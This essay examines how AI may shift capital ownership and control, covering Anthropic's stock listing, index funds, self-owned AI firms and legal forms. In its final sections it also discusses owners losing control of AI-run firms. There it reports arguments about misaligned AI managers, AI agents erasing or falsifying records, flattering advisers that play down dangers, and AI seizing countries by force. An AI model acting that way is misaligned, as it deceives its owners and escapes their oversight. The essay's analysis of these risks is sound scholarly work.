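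Anthropic currently fails all three tests for joining the S&P 500. It has just listed, it sold about 6 per cent of its shares, and it lost about 81 billion dollars in the first half of 2026, according to FitzGerald (2026), in *Anthropic Just Went Public at $1.5 Trillion*. More shares should become available to trade as early investors become free to sell, but an S&P 500 fund cannot buy them before late 2027. Vanguard's S&P 500 fund alone holds 1.7 trillion dollars of savers' money.

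Savers could benefit from either policy. A fund that must buy within weeks may pay too much, and traders who know the date can buy first and sell to it at a higher price. Some respondents to the consultation that Nasdaq (2026) held before changing its rules worried that fast entry would direct savers' money into unproven or overvalued shares. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, compares the funds to geese force-fed for foie gras. But if the company thrives, a fund that waits a year misses that year's growth. The first day of trading in Anthropic's shares gave some support to both sides. The shares opened at 111.50 dollars and later traded near 97. A fund that bought at the opening would have lost 13 per cent by then, while an investor who had paid the offer price of 83 dollars was still 17 per cent ahead.

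### Owning private laboratories through listed companies

Savers in an S&P 500 fund already have a stake in Anthropic, because the fund owns shares in Amazon and in Google's parent company, Alphabet. Before Anthropic's listing, analysts estimated Amazon's stake in the mid-to-high teens per cent, and Google's was roughly 14 per cent (Fortune, 2026). Amazon recorded 16.8 billion dollars of pre-tax gains on its stake in the first quarter of 2026, and these gains reached savers while Anthropic was still private.

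Savers' indirect stake in Anthropic, through funds that own Amazon and Google, may be larger than the stake index funds are now buying. Suppose Amazon and Google together still own a quarter of Anthropic, and the Big Three's funds own a fifth of each company. Savers in those funds then have an indirect claim on 5 per cent of Anthropic, about four times what all index funds may buy in the first month. FitzGerald says only that Amazon and Google will each own more than 5 per cent of Anthropic after the listing, so savers' share could be lower. Savers in funds that own Microsoft also have an indirect stake in OpenAI. Microsoft owned about 27 per cent of OpenAI after its reorganisation in October 2025, although later investors will have reduced that fraction.

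When an index fund owns shares in a company that has invested in an AI company, savers share in the profits but have even less control than in ordinary index investing. For example, an index fund's manager can vote on who runs Amazon, but Amazon's executives decide what to do with its stake in Anthropic.

### What pensions may hold

Some pension funds invest directly in private companies. The Ontario teachers' fund invested in Anthropic in a 2025 funding round, and in 2024 CalPERS raised its private equity target to 17 per cent of its portfolio. Most private equity money goes into ordinary businesses, but large funds can also invest in AI laboratories before they list on a stock exchange.

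Funds such as CalPERS mostly pay pensions of a promised amount, so when they profit from a start-up, most of the gain goes to public employers. Workers with a 401(k) plan would receive such gains directly, but their plans rarely invest in private companies.

American law does not forbid savers' funds from owning the private companies that AI creates. In 2020 the Labor Department said that a 401(k) plan could offer a diversified fund with some private equity in it. Few employers did, partly because workers had sued many plans over high fees. It was also partly because savers expect to move their money on any day, while a stake in a private company can take months to sell. In August 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling the department to make it easier for plans to offer private assets, but the order did not require any employer to offer them.

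Fees could absorb much of the benefit. A private equity fund typically charges 2 per cent a year and a fifth of the profit. If its investments return 12 per cent, the saver receives about 8 per cent, because the fund first deducts 2 points and then takes a fifth of the remaining 10. The saver would receive the same from an index fund that returned 8.05 per cent and charged 0.05 per cent. A typical private fund would therefore have to beat the stock market by about 4 points a year to match an index fund.

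### Could ordinary people legally invest?

David Duvenaud, a computer scientist who helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*, said in 2025 that most people could not legally invest in the companies building advanced AI. This was largely true of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the time. To buy shares directly from a private company, an American usually needs a net worth over $1 million, excluding their home, or an income over $200,000 a year. Investors who qualify also need the company to be willing to sell to them.

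The remark was never true of Alphabet or Meta, and it overlooked the indirect stakes of Amazon and Microsoft shareholders. By December 2026 it no longer applies to Anthropic or xAI, because anyone with a brokerage account can buy shares in Anthropic or in SpaceX, which owns xAI as well as its rocket business. Most people still cannot invest directly in OpenAI.

Savers have a lasting disadvantage because they came late. Anthropic's valuation grew 24-fold in the 20 months before it listed, from 61.5 billion dollars in March 2025. Some of that growth was new money from investors, but the early investors still made gains that later buyers are unlikely to match. A doubling from here would add another 1.5 trillion dollars, slightly more than all the growth up to the listing. If most of AI's economic effect is still to come, savers who buy now could share in most of the dollar gains, although people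 who were already rich made the largest percentage gains.

### What AI shares can insure

AI shares could insure a household that lives on wages, because if AI replaces its work, the shares should rise as its pay falls. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models how well this would work. Andrew Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, wrote the preface and most of an appendix, and AI agents wrote the rest from his outline.

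The model includes a small chance each year of a "singularity", a sudden leap in AI's productivity. In the main example, the leap raises total consumption by half but halves households' share of it. A typical household that consumed 100 dollars' worth of goods now consumes 75 (100 × 1.5 × 0.5), and the owners of private AI companies get the rest. AI shares pay 15 per cent of all dividends before the leap and 32 per cent after it.

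| In a singularity | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total consumption | 100 | 150 | × 1.5 |
| Consumption of a typical household | 100 | 75 | × 0.75 |
| Dividends on AI shares | 15 | 48 | × 3.2 |
| Dividends on other shares | 85 | 102 | × 1.2 |

Households bid up the price of AI shares because the extra dividends come when money is short. In the model, if the yearly chance of a singularity is 0.1 per cent, AI shares cost 10.4 times their yearly dividend and other shares 9.8 times. At a chance of 1 per cent, the multiples are 26.5 and 13.3. This insurance against AI therefore becomes more expensive as people come to think a singularity is more likely. The model also implies that high prices for AI shares need not be a bubble, although it cannot rule one out.

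We can use these figures to estimate how many shares a family would need to offset a fall in wages. Suppose it earns 50,000 dollars a year in wages, and a singularity cuts them by a quarter, or 12,500 dollars. Each dollar of AI dividends rises to 3.20 dollars, a gain of 2.20, so the family needs 5,682 dollars a year of AI dividends before the singularity to make up the loss. At 26.5 times the dividend, those shares cost about 150,000 dollars. The typical shareholding family in the poorer half has 12,600 dollars in shares. If it put all of that into AI companies, the extra dividends would replace 8 per cent of the lost wages.

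In Chen's model, even a richer family could not insure itself fully, because part of the gain goes to founders' stakes, shares in private companies and businesses that do not exist yet. A stock market listing removes only some of this obstacle, since savers who can now buy shares in Anthropic still cannot buy shares in the company that may overtake it in 2030.

Even if the model makes a singularity more than twice as likely to help households as to hurt them, those that cannot insure themselves may still prefer to stop AI development, even if doing so permanently lowered their consumption by 1 per cent. They would let it continue if they could invest in every AI company. Chen concludes that calls to halt AI may partly reflect this lack of insurance.

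Chen admits in the preface that the proposition behind that result is wrong unless the model leaves out the risk of human extinction. The model gives extinction a score of zero and every level of consumption a negative score, so extinction counts as better than being alive. Even without extinction, the result depends on how strongly people dislike risk. In the paper's example, a household is offered a 70 per cent chance of more than doubling its consumption and a 30 per cent chance of losing a quarter of it. The household refuses if its risk aversion, a number that measures how heavily it weighs losses, is 10, but would accept at 4, the value the paper uses for share prices.

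Taxes could protect people who own no shares. If the government taxed AI owners' consumption at 30 per cent and lost 15 per cent of the proceeds to waste, the household in the main example would end up with about 110 dollars instead of 75. In a much larger singularity, with output ten times as high, even a very wasteful scheme would leave the household with 3.5 times what it had before. Unlike a pension fund, the government would not have to guess in advance which companies will succeed.

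### Savers as voters

If owning AI shares makes people less willing to stop AI, it may also make them less willing to regulate it. Chen's model treats the first effect as an improvement because it lets a beneficial technology go ahead. But voters whose pensions depend on AI companies may oppose a rule that would prevent serious harm if they expect it to lower share prices. Share ownership would then weaken voting as a means of controlling AI companies, and voting is one of the few such means that do not depend on wealth.

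Savers' exposure to these companies is already high. Information technology made up 38 per cent of Vanguard's S&P 500 fund in June 2026, according to FitzGerald. That figure excludes Alphabet, Meta and Amazon, which the index puts in other industries. Most savers did not choose to bet on AI. Their exposure rose because their funds track the index, and technology companies grew to make up more of it.

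Suppose a safety law lowered the value of technology shares by 10 per cent and didn't affect other shares. Families between the median and the top tenth own about 230,000 dollars of shares on average, and a family with that much in an S&P 500 fund would lose about 8,700 dollars. A family with 12,600 dollars in the fund would lose about 480, and families without shares would lose nothing. Each adult has one vote however many shares the family owns, so most voters would have little financial reason to oppose the law, and many would gain if it protected their jobs. But richer people vote and donate more, so politicians may hear more from the families with most to lose.

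Governments also have a financial interest in share prices. In the earlier example, a state pension fund had 40 billion dollars in shares and a shortfall of 20 billion, which the state was paying off over 20 years. If 38 per cent of those shares fell by a tenth, the shortfall would grow by 1.5 billion dollars and the state would have to pay another 76 million a year. Legislators might therefore resist a law that would cause such a fall, even if their voters supported it.

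Experimental evidence suggests that owning shares can change how people vote. Before Israel's 2015 election, Saumitra Jha and Moses Shayo gave randomly chosen voters Israeli or Palestinian financial assets and encouraged them to trade for up to seven weeks. These voters became more likely to support parties that favoured the peace process. In Finland, Markku Kaustia, Samuli Knüpfer and Sami Torstila studied customer-owned companies that became listed companies, which made their customers shareholders. The vote for right-of-centre parties rose by about 2 percentage points in the affected areas.

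Neither study involved AI, and the two have different implications for AI regulation. The Finnish result suggests new shareholders may move towards parties that favour business, which often prefer lighter regulation. But Jha and Shayo found that participants became more aware of how conflict could harm the whole economy, and that this mattered more than any direct gain from voting a particular way. Savers who followed their AI shares closely might likewise start to worry about an accident that would damage every company they own, and vote for stricter rules.

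## What happens if AI-run firms accumulate capital faster than households

An *AI-run firm* is a company in which AI systems make most of the operating and strategic decisions, whoever owns it. Such a firm might grow much faster than any household can save, but its growth belongs to its shareholders, so fast growth alone would not make AI the owner of the economy. If savers own a company worth $100 and it earns and reinvests $30, they then own a company worth about $130, even if they saved nothing from their wages.

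*If all invested dollars are managed by agents, will competition consolidate* considers the extreme case, in which AI systems manage everyone's investments and the company that grows fastest buys or outcompetes the rest until it owns everything worth owning. The company never becomes too large to manage, because AI systems can copy themselves. It still has human shareholders, but a few people whose AI systems invested well at the start own most of it.

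An index fund would protect savers from that kind of bad luck. Suppose 100 equal companies compete until one owns the whole economy. A saver who owned a thousandth of each company ends up with a thousandth of the economy. A saver who put the same money into one company has a 1 in 100 chance of owning a tenth of the economy, and otherwise ends up with nothing.

Households' combined share of capital falls only if something other than a household acquires capital. The clearest case is a *self-owned firm*, in which no human holds a claim on the profits, directly or through other entities. Such a firm could reinvest its profits, found new companies, buy newly issued shares, or buy existing shares from households that want money to spend.

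### When households sell shares to each other

Selling shares to pay for consumption does not by itself reduce what households own in total. The economist Nicholas Kaldor showed this in a 1966 model of an economy in which companies retain part of their profits. According to Bernardo (2016), he built the model to support a theorem that workers' saving has no effect on the economy's overall rate of profit.

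Blattner's *Corporate Finance and Income Distribution in a Growing Economy* sets out Kaldor's model, in which households own all the shares. They save a fixed fraction of their wages and dividends by buying shares, and they sell shares to spend part of their capital gains.

Suppose national income is 100 dollars. Companies retain and invest 20 dollars, and pay households the other 80 as wages and dividends. Households save 20 per cent of the 80, so they buy 16 dollars of shares. The retained profit raises the value of their existing shares by 20 dollars, and they spend 80 per cent of that gain, so they also sell 16 dollars of shares. The shares therefore only move from one household to another, and households end the year 20 dollars richer, the same amount that companies retained.

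Share prices adjust to make purchases and sales match. The *valuation ratio*, *v*, is the stock market value of companies divided by the cost of their capital. In Kaldor's solution,

*v = s / (1 − s) × (Y − I) / I*

where *s* is the fraction households save, *Y* is national income and *I* is investment. In the example, *v* is 0.25 × 80 / 20, or 1. If households saved only 10 per cent, *v* would be 0.44, and each dollar of retained profit would add only 44 cents to their wealth. Retained profit therefore enriches shareholders only as far as somebody is willing to pay for the shares.

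Blattner objects that *v* cannot stay far from 1 for long. When shares are worth more than the capital behind them, companies can profitably issue more shares and invest the money, which brings the price back down. If *v* has to be 1, investment adjusts instead, so an economy whose households save 10 per cent would invest 10 dollars a year rather than 20.

Kaldor's model has no share buyers outside the household sector except a negligible number of speculators. If AI cut wages, households might save only 12 dollars while still wanting to sell 16 dollars of shares. A self-owned firm could use its profits to buy the remaining 4 dollars' worth, and household ownership would start to shrink.

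### Pueyo's argument that firms without owners grow faster

The ecologist Salvador Pueyo argues that competition would favour firms that pay nothing to households. Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, imagines very advanced AI in an economy where governments hardly interfere with markets. Firms there grow by reinvesting what they retain. In a simplified form, the retained earnings of all firms together are

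*RE = F(R, L, K) − wL − (i + δ)K − taxes*

Here *F* is the output firms produce from natural resources *R*, labour *L* and capital *K*. Firms pay a wage *w* per unit of labour. For each unit of capital, they pay households *i* in dividends and interest and lose *δ* to wear and tear.

Suppose firms produce 100 dollars of output, pay 50 in wages and 10 in taxes, lose 15 to wear and tear, and pay households 15 for their capital. They keep the remaining 10. If they also kept the 15 they pay for capital, they would have 25 and could grow two and a half times as fast. Pueyo concludes that firms that pay profits to households would probably lose out to firms that have no real owners or are owned by other firms. He compares people who live on the profits of such firms to parasites, and thinks the arrangement would be unstable.

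The argument assumes that firms cannot easily replace retained profit with outside money. Some economists agree. *A Theory of Profits fifty years on* describes the work of Adrian Wood, who in 1975 called the assumption that they can "unrealistic to the point of almost complete irrelevance". But AI developers have raised enormous sums by selling shares, even while making large losses. A self-owned firm could not do that, because anyone who bought its shares would become an owner. It could borrow, but would have to pay interest.

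Pueyo also treats a payment to households as if having owners required it. A company with human shareholders can retain the whole 25 dollars too, which makes its shareholders richer by that amount. Household capital grows more slowly than a self-owned firm's only to the extent that households consume the return on it. The remaining questions are how much they consume and how long a self-owned firm would need to overtake them.

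### How long the race would take

Let *r* be the yearly return on household capital, and *c* the fraction of that return that households consume. Household capital grows at *r(1 − c)*. Suppose self-owned firms reinvest everything and earn *g* more than households do, so that their capital grows at *r + g*. The ratio of self-owned to household capital then grows at

*(r + g) − r(1 − c) = cr + g*

If self-owned firms start with 0.1 per cent of all capital, households have 999 times as much. With continuous compounding, the two are equal after

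*ln(999) / (cr + g) = 6.91 / (cr + g) years*

| Return on household capital | Fraction of return consumed | Extra return of self-owned firms | Growth of the ratio | Years until equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 | 0 | 2.5% | 276 |
| 30% | 0.5 | 0 | 15% | 46 |
| 30% | 0.1 | 0 | 3% | 230 |
| 30% | 0.1 | 10 points | 13% | 53 |
| 30% | 0.1 | −4 points | −1% | never |

A return of 30 per cent is far above what shares have normally paid, but it might be possible if robots could build more robots without human labour. At ordinary returns, AI-run firms without owners would take centuries to overtake households in capital, which would give governments plenty of time to change the rules. At high returns, they could do so within one lifetime, even if they were no better at investing than AI-run firms with owners.

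The starting share of capital has a limited effect on the timing. If the 46-year case is otherwise unchanged, self-owned firms that began with 1 per cent of capital would catch up with households in 31 years, and firms that began with 0.01 per cent would take 61. In both cases, the firms would hold 90 per cent of all capital about 15 years after catching up.

Households would not be poor at that point. In the 46-year case, their capital grows by 15 per cent a year and would end up about 1,000 times as large as at the start. This matches the relative disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

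The formula leaves out wages and taxes. Wages would help households as long as they had any to save. If the government took half of self-owned firms' profits and left household capital untaxed, the ratio would stop growing in the first two cases. In the 53-year case, a tax of about a third would be enough. Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, thinks governments could easily tax the wages of AI systems at more than 50 per cent. A tax at that rate on self-owned firms' profits would stop the ratio growing in every case in the table.

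### Savers would pull ahead of spenders first

The same arithmetic applies between people. Trammell and Patel argue that after full automation, people who consistently save more than others would eventually own almost everything. In the past, when the rich saved more, there were too few workers to operate the extra machines, so the return on capital fell and wages rose, which partly offset the effect of their saving on inequality. Machines that need no workers would remove that offset, and a family that spent its fortune could not rebuild it by working.

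Suppose, in the 46-year case, that half of household capital belongs to spenders who consume half of their return, and the other half to savers who consume a tenth. The spenders' capital grows by 15 per cent a year and the savers' by 27 per cent. Self-owned capital, growing at 30 per cent, overtakes the spenders' capital after 41 years and the savers' after 207. At 41 years, the savers have more than 100 times as much capital as the spenders.

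Most families would therefore lose their place in the economy to other people long before they lost it to self-owned firms. Davidson reaches a similar conclusion for different reasons. He expects AI to concentrate economic power among a few people, and finds it much harder to see how all humans would lose it.

Trammell and Patel expect a growing share of income to go to charitable foundations and family trusts, especially those that commit to spending slowly. American foundations generally have to spend at least 5 per cent of their assets each year, but that would hardly slow their growth if returns were many times higher. If self-owned firms had to follow the same rule in the 46-year case, their capital would still grow by 25 per cent a year, and they would catch up with households in 69 years. Trammell and Patel suggest a minimum spending rate for individuals to help limit inequality. Any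 such rule would also have to cover self-owned firms, or it would help them catch up with households sooner.

### How much value leaks to newcomers

Beren Millidge, who compared today's savers to the landed aristocracy, gives another reason to expect the human share to fall. A landowner knew roughly what a field would yield and could set a rent that took nearly all the surplus. But he could not tell what a factory on the same land would earn, so the industrialist kept much of the profit and reinvested it. Millidge expects investors to have the same trouble judging what AI agents will earn, so the agents would keep some of the value they created and build up their own capital.

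He argues that the original owners' share shrinks geometrically even if they lose only 1 per cent of value to newcomers in each round of growth. The rate of decline depends on what the 1 per cent is measured against.

If they lose 1 per cent of their whole stock each round, their share halves in 69 rounds, because 0.99 multiplied by itself 69 times is about 0.5. But new ventures compete mainly for new value. Suppose the economy doubles in each round, and humans lose 1 per cent of the growth on their own capital. For every 100 dollars they owned, they now have 199 dollars instead of 200, so their share falls by only half a per cent. In general,

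*human share after n doublings = (1 − leak / 2)^n*

| Fraction of their new value that humans lose | Doublings until their share halves |
|---|---|
| 1% | 138 |
| 10% | 14 |
| 50% | 2.4 |

An economy growing at 3 per cent a year would take more than 3,000 years to double 138 times. Even at 30 per cent a year, it would take about 365 years. Either way, output would multiply by more than 10^41, which is physically implausible. A leak of 1 per cent is therefore not much of a threat.

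Millidge believes that far more new value goes to people other than existing owners. He thinks existing owners probably captured less than half of it in the Industrial Revolution, and that the same is true today. If AI agents took the other half, humans would lose most of their share within three doublings. So far, though, the new owners have been people. When a founder becomes a billionaire, other savers own a smaller fraction of the economy, but humans as a whole own as much as before. Millidge's conclusion follows only if AI agents keep their half instead of passing it on to whoever owns them.

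### Buying shares with licence fees

An outsider can also buy an economy's capital without running any of its companies. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) models a country such as Britain that pays about an eighth of its output to a foreign company in AI licence fees.

When companies in the model retain profit, every existing owner's stake grows in proportion, as in Kaldor's example. New shares go to whoever has savings to buy them. The foreign owner buys them with its steady income from licence fees and eventually holds about 70 per cent of the country's capital. If the fees rise as AI does more of the work, the foreign owner ends up with nearly all the capital.

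The owner in Wossnig's model is a company in another country, presumably with human shareholders. A self-owned firm with a valuable AI model to license could do the same. It could buy shares in ordinary companies instead of competing with them, and each sale would be voluntary and at a fair price. A seller who receives 10 dollars for 10 dollars of shares is no poorer, but households own less of the economy once they have spent the money.

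The result depends on the fees lasting. Wossnig points out that the leading AI developers were still losing money, so these profits are a forecast. Competition between AI suppliers could also push the fees down. If the fees last, the country cannot tax the foreign owner through a tax on residents' wealth, but it can tax AI revenue earned in the country or licence fees sent abroad. The same levies would apply to a self-owned firm abroad.

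### Companies that own each other

Households can also seem to own much less than they do. Suppose companies A and B each have factories worth 100 dollars, and each owns 90 per cent of the other's shares. Households hold the remaining 10 per cent of both. Each company's shares are worth its own factories plus its stake in the other:

*V = 100 + 0.9 × V, so V = 1,000*

If two companies are worth 1,000 dollars each and own 90 per cent of each other, households that own the rest hold shares worth 200 dollars. That is the value of all the factories. The two companies' shares add up to 2,000 dollars, but the 1,800 dollars they hold in each other counts the same factories again. If the factories at each company earn 10 dollars and both companies pay out everything they receive, all 20 dollars eventually reach households.

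Households ultimately own all of companies A and B but hold only 10 per cent of the voting shares. If the shares the companies hold in each other could be voted, A's managers could choose B's board and B's managers could choose A's. The boards could then stop paying dividends, and households would have no way to make them resume.

Company law limits this. Under Delaware law, which governs many large American companies, a company may not vote shares in another company that owns a majority of it. So A and B could not vote their stakes in each other, and the households' 10 per cent would decide every shareholder vote. Japan has a similar rule that applies once one company holds a quarter of the other's votes.

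A wider ring could avoid both limits. Suppose ten companies each own 10 per cent of each of the other nine. Other companies in the ring then hold 90 per cent of every company, but no single company holds more than 10 per cent of another. Households, which hold the remaining 10 per cent, still ultimately own all the underlying assets, but the companies' managers could outvote them nine to one.

If the companies in the ring bought the last household shares, no human owners would be left. Households would lose only the tenth of the votes they still had, but they would go from owning all the profits to owning none.

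### Whether a firm can own itself

AI systems cannot currently own property in their own names, so a self-owned firm would need a legal form that people created for other purposes. An ordinary corporation is a poor fit because, for example, Delaware requires its directors to be human. A limited liability company (LLC) is more flexible because its founders can write most of its rules.

The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that someone could set up an LLC, write an agreement that binds it to carry out a computer program's decisions, and then resign as its only member. The program would then control a company that had no owner but could own property and sign contracts. But under a model law that many American states have adopted, an LLC normally dissolves after 90 days without a member, and lawyers disagree about whether the founding agreement could override that rule. Two LLCs might avoid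 the problem if each were the other's only member. They would form a ring of the kind described above, with no household shares left.

Large companies without ordinary owners already exist. A charitable foundation owns about 94 per cent of the German engineering group Bosch. Nobody owns the foundation, and it spends its dividends on purposes such as health and education. People still run the foundation and benefit from its spending, so it is very different from a self-owned AI firm. But the automated charity for mathematical research that Scott Alexander imagined might need little more than a foundation whose trustees always followed an AI system's advice. American tax law makes this harder because it generally limits a private foundation and its insiders to a combined 20 per cent of a business.

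*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes a new legal form that would rule out self-ownership. AI systems would run an "algorithmic corporation", or *A-corp*, but its owners would have to be identifiable humans listed in a public register. The A-corp could hold property, make contracts and be sued. Every official action would need a digital certificate so that courts could trace it to the company and its owners. Arbel and colleagues see this as a modest legal step because Wyoming and Tennessee already recognise companies governed by software rules.

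Even if humans own every A-corp, AI systems might gain control of some of the assets without legally owning anything. Arbel and colleagues note that an owner could take all the assets out of a successful A-corp, but might earn more by rewarding the AI systems that run it with permission to use some of the assets for their own goals. If that came to 10 per cent of the growth in every A-corp, and the systems invested it as successfully as the owners invested the rest, the human share would halve by the time total assets had doubled about 14 times.

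Arbel and colleagues respond to the objection that A-corps could disempower people by arguing that governments could tax A-corps and redistribute the money. Voters could also bar A-corps from critical industries or limit their size. These safeguards depend on governments continuing to act for their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that governments would do so once they no longer needed people's work or taxes.

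### Whether competition would make AI systems into owners

Davidson doubts any economic pressure for AI systems to own capital. A person who wants to compete can tell an AI system to make as much money as possible and then leave it alone. The system makes the same decisions it would in a self-owned firm, without waiting for anyone's approval, and the person keeps the profit. He adds that even if AI systems earned wages, people could make more copies of them until competition pushed those wages down to the cost of running the computers, leaving the AI systems with nothing to invest.

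This is a good argument that *g*, the extra return of self-owned firms, would be close to zero, but it does not address *c*. A person who lives on the profits has to consume some of them, while a self-owned firm can reinvest everything. Davidson's argument explains why self-owned firms might never appear, but such a firm could still outgrow households if somebody created it and the law allowed it to continue.

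Davidson suggests that governments give everyone money from taxes on AI, require them to invest it and let them spend only the interest. This would give everyone a lasting income without annual redistribution. But households that spent all their interest would have a *c* of 1, so their capital would not grow. At a return of 30 per cent, self-owned firms would then grow from 0.1 per cent of all capital to half in only 23 years. The plan would work well if all capital had human owners, and Davidson does want any AI-run company to have a human owner until there is strong evidence that the AI systems can be trusted.

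Jan Kulveit replied that people who live on capital depend heavily on the state to enforce their property rights. Davidson answered that they already depend on it today. Both are right, but a worker who loses her savings today can still earn a wage, which would no longer be possible after full automation.

### Competition for land and energy

A small share of a very large economy might be enough for people to live well, provided they can still buy what they need. In *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus* (2018), the economist Anton Korinek studies when that condition fails. He models both humans and machines as things that use up resources to maintain themselves and multiply. Humans use food and housing, and machines use electricity and spare parts. Each group grows when it gets more than it needs to maintain itself, and shrinks when it gets less. The model does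 not depend on whether machines are conscious.

In his simplest example, humans and machines can do the same work, and total output is

*Y = T^α × (A_h L_h + A_m L_m)^(1 − α)*

*T* is the fixed supply of land and energy. *L_h* and *L_m* are the amounts of human and machine labour, and *A_h* and *A_m* measure how productive each is. In a competitive economy, the owners of land and energy receive the fraction *α* of output.

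Suppose *α*, the share of output that goes to the owners of land and energy, is 0.3, and machines do almost all the work. If humans own all the land and energy, they receive 30 per cent of output, and the other 70 per cent goes to maintaining the machines. Korinek says the machines could be described either as human property or as "emancipated but broke". The difference hardly matters while machines earn only their upkeep, which is also what Davidson expects of AI wages. If machines acquired half the land and energy, humans would receive 15 per cent of output, and the machines would have a surplus they could use to multiply.

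In *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy* (2018), Korinek says that machines could accumulate resources within existing property rights by being more productive or more patient than humans. Higher productivity corresponds to a higher *g* in the race formula, and greater patience corresponds to a household *c* above zero. He also argues that an economy does not need human customers. Machines could produce entirely for other machines, as Alexander's steel and mining companies do.

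In Korinek's model, human wages and population fall towards zero as machines become ever more productive, unless at least one of three conditions holds: humans keep all property; machines don't use the land, energy and other fixed resources that human goods require; or human labour remains essential for something machines need. Full automation would rule out the third condition, and data centres already compete with households for electricity, which makes the second doubtful. Human property rights would therefore matter most.

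In the 46-year case, households have 1,000 times their original capital when self-owned firms catch up, but total capital has grown about 2,000-fold. If the price of land rises in line with total capital, households can afford only half as much land as before. They could buy far more manufactured goods but less of anything that needs space. Pueyo makes the same objection to the view that even a tiny share of an enormous economy would make everyone rich. A tiny share might not buy enough to eat if food needs land that machines can use more profitably.

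Korinek suggests reserving some property rights for humans. A government could, for example, forbid the sale of farmland to self-owned firms. The ban would stop owners from selling to the highest bidder, but it would also keep households from gradually selling off the land that they and their descendants need. Governments could also guarantee everyone a subsistence income or steer the development of technology.

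Korinek thinks large technology companies may be an early example of his machines. These companies use vast resources to maintain and improve themselves, and their wealth is growing, while their shareholders have very limited control. For now the wealth still belongs to the shareholders, so in his model they own the machines even if they do not direct them.

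## Whether legal ownership still gives control when AI systems run the firms

If households keep every share they own today, the profits of companies run by AI systems will still legally belong to them, but they may not be able to decide what those companies do. In 2025, Tom Davidson, Jan Kulveit and David Duvenaud argued about whether they could.

### The exchange about owners without a say

Davidson expects people who own capital to have AI systems invest it for them. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* he argues this would fail for everyone only if the systems were *misaligned*, meaning they pursued goals other than those of the people they work for. Without misalignment, he expects power to concentrate among a small group of owners, executives and officials. Truthful AI advisers could warn this group if it was about to lose control. He thinks all humans could conceivably lose power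 even with aligned AI, but guesses this is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

He also doubts that handing decisions to AI is always a loss. If a system is more competent than its owner and has the same goals, she may get better results by not intervening. On this view, ownership still gives control as long as companies do what their owners would have wanted, even if the owners never make a decision.

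Kulveit replied that an institution can collect income in a person's name without giving that person much say. His example was His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, the British tax authority, which descends from bodies that have collected customs since about the 13th century. Early kings had a lot of influence over these taxes and could spend the money, but the present king has almost no influence over them. Kulveit expects AI systems in companies and governments to serve the institution, even against the people nominally in charge. Davidson asked why those people would not foresee this and change the systems' goals.

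The comparison with the king fits the profit a company retains better than the profit it pays out as dividends. A shareholder can spend her dividends as she likes, which the king cannot do with customs duties. But if an AI-run company retained all its profit, she could benefit only by selling her shares, and buyers would pay little if they expected the company never to pay anything out.

Other participants objected that British kings first lost power by force. Charles I was executed after defying Parliament, and James II was deposed. Later monarchs gave up most of their remaining powers peacefully, but only after these defeats. On this reading, the equivalent would be AI systems seizing some countries by force and the others then surrendering, which is an ordinary AI takeover rather than a gradual one. The objection weakens Kulveit's example as a case of peaceful drift. It also suggests that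 owners may discover how much power they have only when they try to use it against resistance.

### Finding out what the firm does

To change a company's course, its owners must know what it is doing and judge whether they approve. If its managers refuse to change, the owners must replace them, and courts must enforce the decision. AI could make each of these steps harder or easier.

Beren Millidge thinks owners already have little control over managers. Managers know their company from the inside and have strong reasons to focus on it, while an investor with shares in hundreds of companies has little reason to study any of them. He argues that ownership therefore gives investors little more than protection against the worst abuses. He expects AI managers to widen the gap, because they would work faster, take in more information and coordinate more easily with each other, often in new industries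 that people barely understand. People could lose practical control long before they lost their shares, which would undermine Davidson's suggestion that society can wait and respond to gradual disempowerment as it appears.

An AI manager's goals may also be harder to discern than a human manager's. Hadfield and Koh (2025) explain in *An Economy of AI Agents* that developers train AI systems to pursue goals but cannot be sure which goals the systems have learned. Developers also keep their training methods secret, so an owner who asked an independent scientist to examine the system might get no clear answer.

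One of Millidge's readers replied that good alignment would remove the disadvantage. Aristocrats would not have fallen behind in the Industrial Revolution if they had owned half of all capital at its start and half of all industrialists had worked only to enrich them. An owner with an AI adviser as capable as the company's AI manager would be in a similar position. The adviser could read every contract and internal message, which no human shareholder has time to do.

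Company boards already use AI in a small way. *Bots in the boardroom* (Birchall, 2026) reports that directors use it to summarise papers, rehearse meetings and challenge management, often without a formal policy. *How AI could raise the standard of corporate governance* (Jørgensen, 2026) argues that this is narrowing the information gap between executives and directors, who work part-time and have depended on what executives chose to show them. But executives have the same tools, and a summary of the board papers cannot reveal what executives left out of them, so an owner's adviser would need access to the company's own records. Hadfield and Koh warn that AI agents might erase or falsify records unless somebody builds systems to prevent it.

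### Judging what the adviser finds

Suppose a company's AI systems make 1 million decisions a day, and 100 of them harm the owners. An AI adviser checks them all, catches 90 of the 100 and wrongly flags one in every thousand of the others. It raises about 1,090 alarms a day, of which 90 are real, so a human would have to investigate about 12 alarms to find each real problem.

Owners would probably give that job to another AI system. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Zhong of how to order the people and machines that check a decision. Each checker gets a score:

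*score = chance of correcting an existing error / chance of introducing a new one*

Checkers with higher scores should come later. If a human corrects 30 per cent of errors and introduces new ones 5 per cent of the time, her score is 6 (30 divided by 5). An AI system that corrects 60 per cent and introduces 5 per cent scores 12, so it should check last. Hadfield and Koh think humans probably still belong at the end, but see no reason why this must last. The model also assumes that everyone agrees on what counts as an error, and an owner and an AI manager might not.

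A second AI system helps most when it makes different mistakes from the first. If a manager's internal checks and an owner's adviser each miss 10 per cent of harmful decisions independently, only 1 per cent would get past both. If both run on the same model and share its blind spots, 10 per cent could get past both. Hadfield and Koh point out that copies of one system working in many companies would make correlated mistakes. Savers would have a further reason to worry if they bought advice from the company that also supplied the manager.

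People may also prefer bad advice. In making the best case he can for the view he rejects, Davidson imagines companies selling AI systems that subtly flatter their users and play down long-term dangers. Some people would still pay for truthful advice and keep their influence, but they would be a shrinking minority.

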